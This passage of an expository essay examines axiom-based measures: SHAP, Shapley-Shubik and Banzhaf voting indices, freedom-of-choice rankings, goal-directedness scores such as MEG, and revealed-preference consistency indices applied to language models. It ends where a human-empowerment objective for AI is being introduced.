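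A defender of SHAP can reply that it was meant to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline, not to answer questions about small changes, and that it divides the gap correctly whatever the model does in between. That reply is fair, but it gives up many of the uses that made SHAP popular. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, defend axioms on different grounds. They argue that when two methods disagree, there is usually no answer to which is correct, but axioms at least turn the dispute into an explicit choice between assumptions. They also hold that every attribution method makes assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the value function, the baseline and similar choices along with the result.

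### Voting power

In voting, the rules define the game, so nobody has to decide how to remove a player. A group has value 1 if its votes can pass a motion and 0 otherwise. Yet two well-known indices of voting power give different results.

Suppose voter A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three. The winning groups are A and B, A and C, and all three together. The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value of this game. It is the share of the possible orders of arrival in which a voter turns a losing group into a winning one. A does this in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the indices are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The Banzhaf index counts the winning groups that would lose without the voter, which gives three for A and one each for B and C. Dividing by the total of five gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

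Shapley's additivity axiom doesn't suit voting, because adding two voting games can give a coalition a value of 2, and the result is then no longer a voting game. *An Axiomatization of the Shapley-Shubik Index for Interval Decisions* (2019) explains that the transfer axiom replaces it. Any two voting rules can be combined into one rule that passes whatever either would pass and another that passes only what both would. Transfer requires a voter's power under the two new rules to add up to the same total as under the original two. In 1975 Pradeep Dubey proved that only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies transfer, symmetry, efficiency and the null player axiom.

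The example is easy to calculate this way. A motion passes if A and B agree or if A and C agree. A has power ½ under each of these two rules alone, and ⅓ under the rule that needs all three voters. A's power is therefore ½ + ½ − ⅓ = ⅔.

*Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) notes that Dubey and Shapley derived the Banzhaf index from a different set of axioms in 1979. They dropped efficiency and required the total power to match the total number of times that any voter is critical. This axiom looks rather as if it was chosen to fit the formula. The result applies to the raw index, which divides a voter's count by the number of possible groups of other voters and gives 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 here. The percentages people usually quote restore efficiency but break transfer. With those percentages, A's figures under the two new rules are 3/5 and 1/3, which add up to 14/15,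 while A's figures under the original two rules add up to 1. So the theorem doesn't support the version of the index in common use. Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano later found characterizations of the two indices that differ in only one axiom, apart from the choice of scale.

Philip Straffin's probabilistic model makes the difference easier to judge than the axioms do. Suppose each voter votes yes with probability p. A's vote decides the result unless B and C both vote no, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². B's vote decides it when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p). If p is 1/2, these probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, the raw Banzhaf indices. If all voters share a single p drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the probabilities average 2/3 and 1/6, the Shapley–Shubik indices.

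The Banzhaf index therefore suits voters whose opinions are independent, and Shapley–Shubik suits voters who tend to be swayed together. Efficiency is secondary on this reading. It requires the values to add up to 1, which is necessary when dividing a prize but not when measuring each voter's chance of casting a decisive vote.

When voters differ only in how many votes they have, as here, the two indices rank them in the same order. A voter with more votes can replace one with fewer in any winning group, so the voter with more votes is decisive at least as often, whatever p is. The indices can rank two voters differently when neither can always replace the other. Suppose a motion passes if both members of a panel approve it, or if at least three members of a separate five-member committee do. In a second version, a chair can also pass any motion alone.

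| | Panel member | Committee member |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik, no chair | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| Raw Banzhaf, no chair | 0.250 | 0.281 |
| Shapley–Shubik, with chair | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Raw Banzhaf, with chair | 0.125 | 0.141 |

Without the chair, one index gives all seven people equal power and the other does not. Adding the chair makes the two indices rank panel members and committee members in opposite orders. Committee members are most often decisive when opinion is evenly divided, and the coin-toss model covers only that case.

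### The same gap in measures of agency

The earlier proof that five axioms leave only normalized return has the same limitation as Shapley's. Its axioms take random behaviour as the point of comparison, and the proof doesn't justify that choice. Suppose a developer cares about what training added, and the untrained mouse already found the cheese 70% of the time. If we replace "acts at random" with "acts as it did before training" throughout the axioms, the same argument leaves one measure for policies that do at least as well as the new default. The score of the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time then falls from 0.6 of the maximum to a third, (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4). Its MEG falls from 0.19 to 0.03 if we change the default in the same way. Both versions of normalized return have a uniqueness proof, so the developer can't use uniqueness to choose between them.

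Dividing credit for an agent's behaviour among its parts raises the same two problems as feature attribution. Suppose an AI agent consists of a language model and the software that lets it act, and it completes 80% of its tasks. If either part is removed, it completes none, so each part has a Shapley value of 40 points. But a developer who asks what this year's improvements achieved would replace each part with last year's version instead of removing it. Say the old system completed 50%, the old system with the new model 75%, and the old system with the new software 55%. The new model then gets 25 points of the 30-point improvement and the new software gets 5.

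The model's share also depends on how the analyst divides the agent into parts. If the analyst counts the software as two parts, memory and tools, and the agent needs both, the model's share of the 80 points drops from 40 to about 27, even though the agent has not changed. MEG is sensitive to the choice of variables too, as the example of the weak-nosed mouse showed.

The purpose of the measurement often narrows down choices like these, although some researchers would say they make every judgment of agency relative to a frame. A company deciding which part of its agent to upgrade next should compare each part with the available alternative. A regulator who wants to know whether the model would be harmless without the software should remove the software and test what the model can still do.

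## Check whether the index distinguishes anything: freedom of choice and goals read from behaviour

Axioms can rule out every ranking but one, with nothing arbitrary in the inputs, and that ranking can still ignore the differences people care about. Freedom of choice is the standard example. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, stated three mild axioms for comparing menus and proved that the only ranking that satisfies them is by number of options. Measures of goal-directedness can fail in a similar way. If the analyst allows every conceivable goal, even a broken thermostat gets the highest score.

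### Three axioms that leave only counting

A menu here is a set of options from which a person may pick one. The axioms are:

- **No choice.** Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- **Expansion.** Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence.** Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

The ranking must also be transitive. We can then prove by induction on size that equal-sized menus tie. Menus with one option tie by the first axiom. Suppose that all menus with n options tie, and take two menus with n + 1. If they share an option, removing it from both leaves two menus with n options, which tie, and by independence they still tie when we put the option back. If they share no options, we form a third menu by replacing one option in the second with one from the first. This third menu shares an option with each of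 the original two, so it ties with both, and by transitivity the original two tie with each other.

Larger menus rank higher because of the expansion axiom. Under this axiom, a choice between a train and a bicycle offers more freedom than a train alone. By independence, this remains true when we add the same further options to both menus, so every extra option adds freedom.

It follows that four cars that differ only in colour offer more freedom than a car, a train and a bicycle.

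All three axioms are necessary. Without the first, we could give each option a positive weight and add up the weights. Without the second, we could call all menus equal. Without the third, we could rank menus by the distance between their two most different options. Weights alone don't solve the problem of the cars, though, because a blue car with the same weight as a train still adds as much as the train would to a menu that already has a red car.

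### Repairing the ranking

Pattanaik and Xu described counting options as naive. Van Hees (2004) reports in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their result as "a sort of impossibility theorem" and suggested giving up independence. A train alone offers as much freedom as a blue car alone, so independence requires the two to remain equal when a red car is added to each. But a train and a red car offer more choice than a blue car and a red car.

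Amartya Sen instead rejected the no-choice axiom. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) quotes an example in which he compares being allowed only to walk home with being allowed only to hop home on one leg. Sen thinks it absurd to say that someone who would rather walk has equal effective freedom in both cases. Van Hees replies that preferences determine how valuable freedom is, not how much of it there is. Sen and van Hees are therefore asking for different indices, though both use the word "freedom".

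One repair uses the preferences that a reasonable person might have, rather than the chooser's own. Nearly a decade before Pattanaik and Xu, Jones and Sugden proposed that a new option adds freedom exactly when some reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. This conflicts with the no-choice axiom, which requires all single-option menus to offer equal freedom. If every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, adding walking to a menu of only hopping adds freedom, but adding hopping to a menu of only walking does not. Walking alone therefore offers as much freedom as having both options, and more than hopping alone.

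Barberà and colleagues see a weakness in the rule about adding better options. If choosing is valuable because it exercises judgment, adding an obviously superior option to three that are hard to compare may leave less to think about. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed counting only the options that some reasonable person would rank best. But someone who prefers cars to trains and doesn't care about colour would rank a red car and a blue car joint best, so both would count. Their proposal also requires someone to decide whose preferences are reasonable.

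Another repair uses the diversity of the options. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed ranking menus by the range they span. Suppose the options are political opinions on a left–right scale. By this ranking, a law that permits only the two extremes allows as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything in between. Van Hees points out that it even allows more than a law that bans only the extreme right.

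Van Hees tried to use degrees of difference instead. Under one of his axioms, if two menus offer equal freedom, a new option adds more freedom to the menu from which it is more distant. If one menu already offers more freedom, it still does after the option is added to both, provided the option is at least as far from it as from the other menu. These requirements can contradict the no-choice axiom when distance means distance to the nearest option, even though both sound reasonable.

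Suppose a menu can offer holidays of one, two, three or four weeks, and that {1} and {4} tie because each has a single option. Adding the three-week holiday to both makes {1, 3} beat {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. Adding the two-week holiday next preserves that order, because it is one week from the nearest option on either menu, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. By the same reasoning, adding the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second makes {2, 3, 4} beat {1, 2, 3}.

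Adding up all the distances between options avoids this contradiction, but it can reward a near-copy more than a distinct option. If a menu has options at 0 and 10 on some scale, adding a third at 5 raises the total by 5 + 5 = 10. Adding one at −0.1 instead raises it by 0.1 + 10.1 = 10.2, though it hardly differs from the option at 0. Van Hees added an axiom to limit the credit for near-copies, but this led to another contradiction. Some diversity measures avoid these contradictions by using a weaker independence axiom, but every version needs information about similarity that was not in the original axioms. A recent metric of human power that counts attainable goals must also deal with near-duplicates.

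### Any behaviour maximizes something

In AI safety, the property "maximizes a utility function" can turn out to be empty. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. This is an objection to the inference that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility and therefore pursue goals. The inference draws on arguments that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be using a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does strictly better in at least one situation.

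A robot that only twitches is a perfect maximizer of a function defined over complete histories, which record everything it observes and does from start to finish. The function assigns 1 to each history in which every movement is the one the robot's policy would make, and 0 to all the others, so the robot always gets 1. A system that moves at random maximizes a function that assigns the same number to every history, because no policy can then do better than any other.

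So the bare property excludes nothing, and its strength is zero by Endriss and Schmidtlein's definition. This is consistent with the theorem that choices fit a utility function exactly when they are complete and transitive. People's choices can fail to be transitive, but whether they do depends on what counts as the same alternative on two occasions.

Suppose a trader pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. If only the final fruit and money matter, and more money is better, the trader would have done better to refuse every swap. If the whole history matters, the trader may like trading. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the joking example of an airline that boasts of having exploited a passenger in this way, though the passenger, who has paid to end up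 back at home, isn't worried.

Grace nonetheless argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments do imply some pressure towards goal-directedness. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* separates the logical point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour from the question of how systems will differ if they tend to become more coherent.

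That separation seems right, because the pressure has to come from something other than the theorem, and training is one plausible source. If developers reward a system only for outcomes, it will tend to lose habits such as paying to trade in circles, even though some utility function would make those habits rational. But then the conclusion rests on how developers train systems, which one could check directly.

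### What MEG measures when any goal is allowed

MEG improves on the bare property because it doesn't give a positive score for every utility function that a system maximizes. A constant function predicts random behaviour, so it yields a score of 0. A function that rewards exactly what the system does is a bigger problem, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for it.

If the policy isn't deterministic, let the utility of each move in each situation be the logarithm of the probability that the system makes it. With β = 1, the model policy then matches the system's behaviour exactly, so no model can predict it better. The score is the maximum, L, minus the entropy of the policy, which means MEG measures how predictable the system is. (If some moves have zero probability, the score approaches L minus the entropy as their utility falls without limit.)

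For each mouse in the table, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each column gives the highest MEG for any utility function over the variables in its heading.

| Mouse | Whether it gets the cheese | Which side it ends up on | Its move and the cheese's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finds the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Finds it 80% of the time on either side | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
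| Always finds it on the left, 60% of the time on the right | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.36 |

In the last column, the mouse that always goes left scores as high as the one that always finds the cheese. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C, an example from *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, would also get the maximum score when the goal is its own setting.

Leaving variables out can be just as misleading. In the middle column, the mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0, because a utility function that depends only on where the mouse ends up can't take account of where the cheese was. MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that the instruction has to be among the target variables, or a chatbot that faithfully does whatever users ask may look aimless.

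### Excluding rigged goals

MacDermott and colleagues recognize that every measure of goal-directedness needs some way to exclude utility functions that merely copy the behaviour. They leave the system's actions out of the target variables and use, for example, the states of the environment instead. This works only if the states don't reveal the actions. In the middle column of the table, the target is the mouse's final position, which isn't an action, but it reveals the move. The mouse that always goes left therefore still gets the maximum.

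Another option is to penalize complicated goals. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg calculate the probability that an observed system is an agent pursuing a goal rather than a device. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the method starts with a Solomonoff prior over utility functions, which gives more weight to those that a shorter program can describe, halving the weight for each extra bit. The method also assumes that an agent takes the best action except for a fraction of the time, when it acts at random.

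A simplified calculation shows how such a penalty works. Suppose a mouse makes 20 moves, all towards cheese that changes sides unpredictably. A bare list of the moves takes 20 bits, so its weight is 2⁻²⁰. Suppose that describing the goal of reaching the cheese takes 8 bits, and that an agent with this goal acts at random a tenth of the time. Each observed move then has probability 0.95, and the goal's weight is 2⁻⁸ × 0.95²⁰, about 1,470 times the list's. A rigged goal of making exactly those 20 moves lacks this advantage because it takes as long to describe as the list.

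But the result depends on the programming language. If describing the cheese goal takes 25 bits in another language, the list is favoured by about 90 to 1. A longer record of behaviour would eventually outweigh that difference, but the analyst may not have one. Simplicity also doesn't always separate agents from devices. The rule "step towards the smell" might take 8 bits too, and since it predicts every move with certainty, it would be favoured over the goal by nearly 3 to 1.

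A more direct test is to change the consequences of a system's actions and see whether its behaviour adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) bases its account on this idea. If an experimenter reroutes a maze so that the left path leads to the right side, a mouse that wants the cheese should learn to take the other path, while a wind-up toy that happened to run towards the cheese will keep running the same way. The test also excludes the rigged goals above, because a system whose goals concern only its own movements has no reason to change them when their consequences change.

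But the analyst has to decide what counts as the system and how long to wait. A neural network with fixed weights might keep taking the old path, even though training in the new maze would have produced a network that took the other one. If the system includes training, it adapts. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method requires someone to label by hand which variables describe ordinary events, such as the mouse's move, and which describe the mechanisms behind them. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer, whereas MEG gives a degree.

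Researchers could instead look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who train classifiers on models' internal activations and treat sparse training signals as a mark of goal-directedness. This again requires a judgment about which examples are goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that another classifier did no better than chance at telling from the weights which task a network had learned. This is weak evidence against looking for goals inside a system, because sorting points into two groups is very different from pursuing a goal, and they concede that the choice of classifier might explain the failure.

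### Is every judgment of agency relative?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that choices like these are unavoidable. It starts from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. The paper argues that applying any of these four conditions requires some prior commitment, and it calls the whole set of commitments a reference frame.

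The paper illustrates the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it. One can similarly draw the boundary of a learning system around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and this choice can change which policy is optimal. To illustrate the source of action, the paper contrasts a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Telling the two apart requires a causal model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results depend on the variables in the model.

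Inferring goals from behaviour requires a further principle, because a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Whether a system is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A policy that maps each input to an output seems adaptive because it responds to its surroundings, but one could also call it fixed because the mapping never changes.

The examples make a good case that some choice is always necessary, but they don't show that the choice is arbitrary, which the paper also asserts. One possible boundary can predict behaviour far better than another, and the paper suggests that predictive power might be a principle for choosing between frames. The argument is philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

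MEG depends on the choice of target variables. In Rajcic and Søgaard's cases of the missing cheese and the black hole, MEG is always 0 for the original target, but it need not be 0 for a different one. A mouse that keeps returning to the square where the cheese used to be can score well when the target is reaching that square, and a mouse that always goes left into the black hole scores 0.69 when the target is entering from the left.

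Their problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that goes for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If cheddar is the only cheese available, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" make the same predictions and receive the same score. Offering brie as well would distinguish these two goals, but distinguishing "get cheddar" from "get cheddar today" would need another test, as would each further detail. MEG for an unknown goal is the highest score of any goal in a class, so adding more detailed goals to the class can raise the score but never lower it. An analyst who is allowed to add detail after watching the system can therefore find a goal that fits almost any regular behaviour.

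Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. One can reply that a measurement can be relative and still objective. If a train is travelling at 100 km/h, a passenger walking forwards inside it might move at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track, and both figures are objective. Likewise, once an analyst states the boundary, the variables, the candidate goals and the point of comparison, anyone can check that the 80% mouse has a MEG of 0.19 towards getting the cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard do accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions prominently and apply them only in suitable settings.

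Nobody has a general rule for converting agency scores between frames, as we do for speeds when we know how fast the train is moving. If a mouse scores 0.69 towards getting the cheese, we still have to go back to its behaviour to calculate its score towards ending up on the left. A score from one frame therefore can't support a claim about agency in general.

An analyst can still guard against an empty result by fixing the frame before seeing the behaviour and then scoring a few systems that ought to do badly, such as the broken thermostat. It also helps to try several reasonable frames. In the table, the mouse that always finds the cheese scores at least as high as the 80% mouse under all three frames, but how it compares with the mouse that always goes left depends on the frame.

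## Compare the rankings of rival indices: how consistent a chooser is

Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can depend on anything. Economists who test for utility maximization therefore limit what the function may depend on, and since the 1970s they have built indices of how close a chooser comes to passing such tests. These indices are the nearest precedent for measures of goal-directedness, because they too compare behaviour with the goal that fits it best. Several are in use, and they can rank the same choosers differently for consistency.

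### A test that choices can fail

The usual data are a list of purchases, each with the prices at the time. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost no more, the purchase reveals that the shopper likes the first at least as much. If the other would have cost less, the purchase reveals a strict preference for the first. Under the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), if a chain of purchases reveals that the shopper likes bundle A at least as much as bundle B, no purchase may reveal a strict preference for B over A.

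In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they maximize some utility function that depends only on the bundle and never reaches satiation, meaning that some slightly different bundle is always better. Without the second condition, a constant function would fit any purchases.

Suppose that on Monday apples cost $2 and bananas $1, and a shopper spends $5 on two apples and a banana when one apple and two bananas would have cost $4. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $5 on one apple and two bananas when two apples and a banana would have cost $4. Each purchase reveals a strict preference for the bundle bought over the cheaper one, so the two revealed preferences contradict each other and the choices violate GARP.

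Afriat's theorem also turns the test into inequalities. The data pass if we can find a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ),

where xₜ is the bundle bought at prices pₜ. For the fruit shopper, the right-hand side is negative in both directions, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other. When suitable numbers do exist, the function U(x) = minₜ [uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)] is one that the purchases maximize.

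A yes-or-no test of GARP puts someone who errs once in the same class as someone who chooses at random, because one mistake is enough to fail. In an experiment that Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) analyse in *GARP-EFM*, 154 people each divided a budget among three goods 50 times, and only 20 satisfied GARP.

### Five scores for Alice and Bob

In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) argues that one person can have less stable preferences than another and still look more rational on Afriat's index, the most widely used of these measures. To illustrate with the fruit prices, suppose that in ten shopping trips Alice makes Monday's purchase nine times and Tuesday's once, while Bob makes each five times.

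- **Afriat's critical cost efficiency index** counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. At 0.8 the limit is $4, exactly the price of the rejected bundle, so neither purchase reveals a strict preference any more.
- **Varian's index** allows a different fraction for each purchase and, in the version used here, takes the highest average that removes the contradictions. Alice needs a reduction of about a fifth on one purchase, and Bob needs it on five.
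- **The Houtman–Maks index** is the largest share of the purchases that are consistent with one another. *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) describes the calculation as finding the fewest outliers to delete. It is NP-hard, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes, so no known method is efficient on every large data set.
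- **The money pump index** measures how much a trader could extract. The trader buys an apple and two bananas for $4 on a Monday, sells them to the shopper for $5 on a Tuesday, and does the reverse with the other bundle. This earns $2 for every $10 the shopper spends.
- **The swaps index** looks for the ranking of options that best fits the choices. For each choice, it counts the available options that rank above the chosen one, and then takes the average.

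| Index | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat (1 is fully consistent) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian (1 is fully consistent) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Houtman–Maks (1 is fully consistent) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Money pump, average per conflicting pair (0 is fully consistent) | 20% | 20% |
| Money pump, total weighted by frequency (0 is fully consistent) | $0.18 | $0.50 |
| Swaps (0 is fully consistent) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two money pump rows differ because Alice has 9 conflicting pairs of purchases and Bob has 25. *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) uses the total and weights each pair by how often the two purchases occur.

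A small price change gives Bob a higher score than Alice on Afriat's index. If the more expensive fruit costs $3 instead of $2 on Alice's trips, her bundles cost $7 and the alternatives $5, so her score falls to 5/7, or 0.71. Bob now looks more rational even though his preferences are less stable, since he is evenly split between two while Alice still follows one nine times in ten.

Someone worried about a single serious lapse may still want Afriat's index. But it is a poor guide to whether one stable goal explains most of a system's behaviour, which is closer to what people usually want from a measure of goal-directedness. The Houtman–Maks and swaps indices are better suited to that.

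### What a score of 0.8 means

Economists often take an Afriat score of 0.8 to mean that the chooser wastes 20% of their income. Echenique calls this reading questionable, and the fruit example shows one reason to doubt it. If Alice prefers the bundle with two apples, her only mistake was to spend $5 on a bundle she likes less than one costing $4, so she wasted $1 of the $50 she spent, or 2%. By the same calculation, Bob wasted 10%, though he may have wasted nothing if his tastes change from trip to trip.

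Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, reply that the index has a clear meaning as a measure of cost efficiency. They interpret a score of 0.8 using utility functions that are continuous and always increase with more goods. Under every such function, the shopper could have saved about 20% or more on at least one purchase without being worse off, and under at least one such function, the shopper could not have saved materially more than 20% on any purchase.

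This is a good answer to the complaint that the number is hard to interpret. But it describes the worst purchase, so it doesn't support the common interpretation in terms of total income, and it doesn't help distinguish Alice from Bob.

A chooser can get a perfect score even if they could have bought the same goods for 20% less. Polisson and Quah consider someone who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost $1, and two of each when both cost $2. These purchases satisfy GARP and cost $10 in total. Buying the larger bundle at the low prices and the smaller one at the high prices would have cost $8. Polisson and Quah think the index is right to ignore this, because the second purchase might be for a festival.

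Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, gives a psychological interpretation of Afriat's index. Suppose a shopper has a stable preference but notices that one bundle is better than another only if the difference is large enough. The just-noticeable difference is how many times larger a bundle must be for the shopper to be sure to notice the improvement. Dziewulski proves that Afriat's index is the inverse of the smallest such factor that can explain the data, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to a factor of 1.25.

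This interpretation makes the tie between Alice and Bob less strange. On Monday, $5 would have bought 25% more than one apple and two bananas, and neither shopper noticed that this was better than what they bought. The version published in 2020 describes Afriat's index as ad hoc before giving it this foundation. The theorem explains what the index could be measuring, but it does not provide a list of axioms that only this index satisfies.

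### The axiom behind the swaps index

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that only the swaps index, up to a positive multiple, satisfies their seven axioms. They work with a finite set of options, a strict ranking of them, and data on how often a person makes each choice from each menu. Most of the axioms are fairly mild. For instance, the index must be zero exactly when one ranking explains every choice, and renaming the options must not change its value.

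Disjoint Composition is the axiom that separates swaps from Houtman–Maks. Suppose a diner normally prefers soup and pasta to toast. Under this axiom, ordering toast once when both soup and pasta are available is as inconsistent as ordering it twice, once when soup is the only alternative and once when pasta is. Houtman–Maks counts one error in the first case and two in the second. If we measure Houtman–Maks as the share of choices to discard, it satisfies the other six axioms, so the choice between the two indices depends on whether we accept Disjoint Composition.

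For example, suppose a diner orders from menus that offer two or more of four dishes. Of the orders, 99% are spread evenly over all such menus and fit the ranking soup, pasta, salad, toast, from best to worst. The other 1% are from the full menu. If those are all for pasta, the swaps index is 0.01. If they are all for toast, it is 0.03, because each order passes over three better dishes instead of one. The Houtman–Maks index is 0.99 in both cases.

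The other indices fail different axioms. Afriat's index violates continuity. Even if Alice's odd purchase becomes one in a million, her score stays at 0.8, and it jumps to 1 only when the purchase disappears. Varian's index depends on prices, so exchanging the names of two bundles can change it. The money pump total depends on products of frequencies, so it violates an axiom that requires the index to be piecewise linear.

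Apesteguia and Ballester defend Disjoint Composition by pointing out that economists build their accounts of welfare from comparisons between two options. That defense is reasonable if passing over three better dishes is three times as bad as passing over one. But suppose one of the three is a soup, and the restaurant lists it as two dishes, one in a white bowl and one in a blue bowl. A customer who orders toast then passes over four better dishes instead of three. MEG has the same problem with copied actions.

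A better argument for the swaps index is that it can recover a preference from choices that include mistakes. Suppose a diner likes soup best, then pasta, then salad, and makes 100 orders.

| Menu | Soup | Pasta | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta and salad | – | 10 | 12 |
| All three | 60 | 12 | 6 |

Houtman–Maks wrongly ranks salad above pasta, because that ranking requires discarding only 28 orders and the true one requires discarding 30. The swaps index recovers the true ranking, which requires 36 swaps, while the other requires 40. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the swaps index always recovers the true ranking if, for any two options, the diner chooses the better one more often across all the menus that contain both. The guarantee doesn't cover people who often overlook good options. Lu and Netzer extend the result to shoppers with budgets, under a similar condition that some models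 of error meet and others violate.

### Scoring language models

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known application to language models. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, and repeated this 100 times in each of four settings: risky assets, payments now or in a month, payments to itself or to someone else, and food. Its average Afriat scores were between 0.997 and 0.999, while people given the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. GPT-3.5 was also more consistent than people by the Houtman–Maks and money pump indices, so at least this comparison didn't depend on the choice of index.

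The model's average score depended on the wording of prices, even though the available bundles stayed the same. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average fell to between 0.884 and 0.901 in three settings and to 0.698 when the model was dividing money with someone else. People's scores also fell, but by less.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four models from 2024 and early 2025. The table gives average Afriat scores for the risk task, again over 100 runs of 25 decisions.

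| Model | One question at a time | All 25 in one prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The two small models remained sensitive to the format, but the two larger ones had almost stopped making detectable errors, so such a test can no longer rank the stronger models. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) suggests richer problems, which are easy to generate for a language model, and proposes using the shortfall from a perfect Afriat score as a penalty in training. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) moves beyond budgets by applying a version of GARP to models' answers to moral questions. It repeats a survey with different but overlapping sets of permitted answers.

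Scores from different tests are hard to compare. The people who divided a budget among three goods 50 times averaged 0.870, well below those who divided one between two goods 25 times in the study by Chen and colleagues. The samples also differed, but a longer test gives a chooser more chances to contradict itself, and a single purchase always passes. Random behaviour therefore has no fixed score on these indices, whereas MEG always gives it zero. To account for this, Chen and colleagues simulated random choosers on the budgets from their study, and 99.9% of them violated GARP. Aguiar and Kashaev also cite evidence that Afriat's index is highly sensitive to the design of the experiment.

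### Whose preference is it?

A high score is evidence that one preference could explain a set of answers, but much weaker evidence that the system wants anything. A one-line program that always puts 50 points into each account gets a perfect score, because an even split maximizes the product of the two amounts. The program would also pass Chen and colleagues' check that the model bought less of a good as its relative price rose. GPT-3.5 seems to have done more, since its fitted preferences imply that it moved points towards the cheaper good, but the consistency score alone can't distinguish it from the program.

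The preference may also come from the prompt. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as people of various ages, sexes, ethnic groups, education levels and occupations. None of these personas significantly changed any model's Afriat score. In separate games about sharing, cooperation and risk, however, personas significantly changed the models' choices in 36% of the comparisons. A model can thus be about equally consistent in many roles while choosing differently in them. Some personas may make a model less consistent, though, since Andrews cites a 2025 study in which specialist roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

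Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role. This is a sensible way to check whether a model plays a role coherently, but it makes the result even less informative about any goal the model keeps across roles. Andrews states that coherence doesn't restrict which objective a system has, and that a perfectly coherent system could have terrible beliefs and aims.

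A low score is also ambiguous, because a language model that shops for two users with different tastes could produce exactly Bob's record while serving both perfectly.

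## Audit a full derivation: a metric of human power built from axioms

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) base a formula on 36 axioms to measure what a person could bring about, whereas revealed-preference indices score the choices a person has already made. They propose that an AI system should choose its actions to increase this measure, so a doubtful axiom could change how the system treats people.

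Power here means the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. It is closely related to agency, although someone can have the power to do many things without pursuing any of them. The AI needs a model of what a person would do if they had each possible goal, and of what would happen as a result, but it doesn't try to learn what the person actually wants. The calculation starts with one person's capability to attain one goal, then combines the results across goals, people, moments in time and uncertain futures, in that order.

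### Capability for one goal

A goal is a set of states of the world in which the person has what they want. Six axioms govern the capability to attain it:

- **Consequentialism.** Capability depends only on how probable the different courses of events are.
- **Zero grounding.** It is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of attaining the goal.
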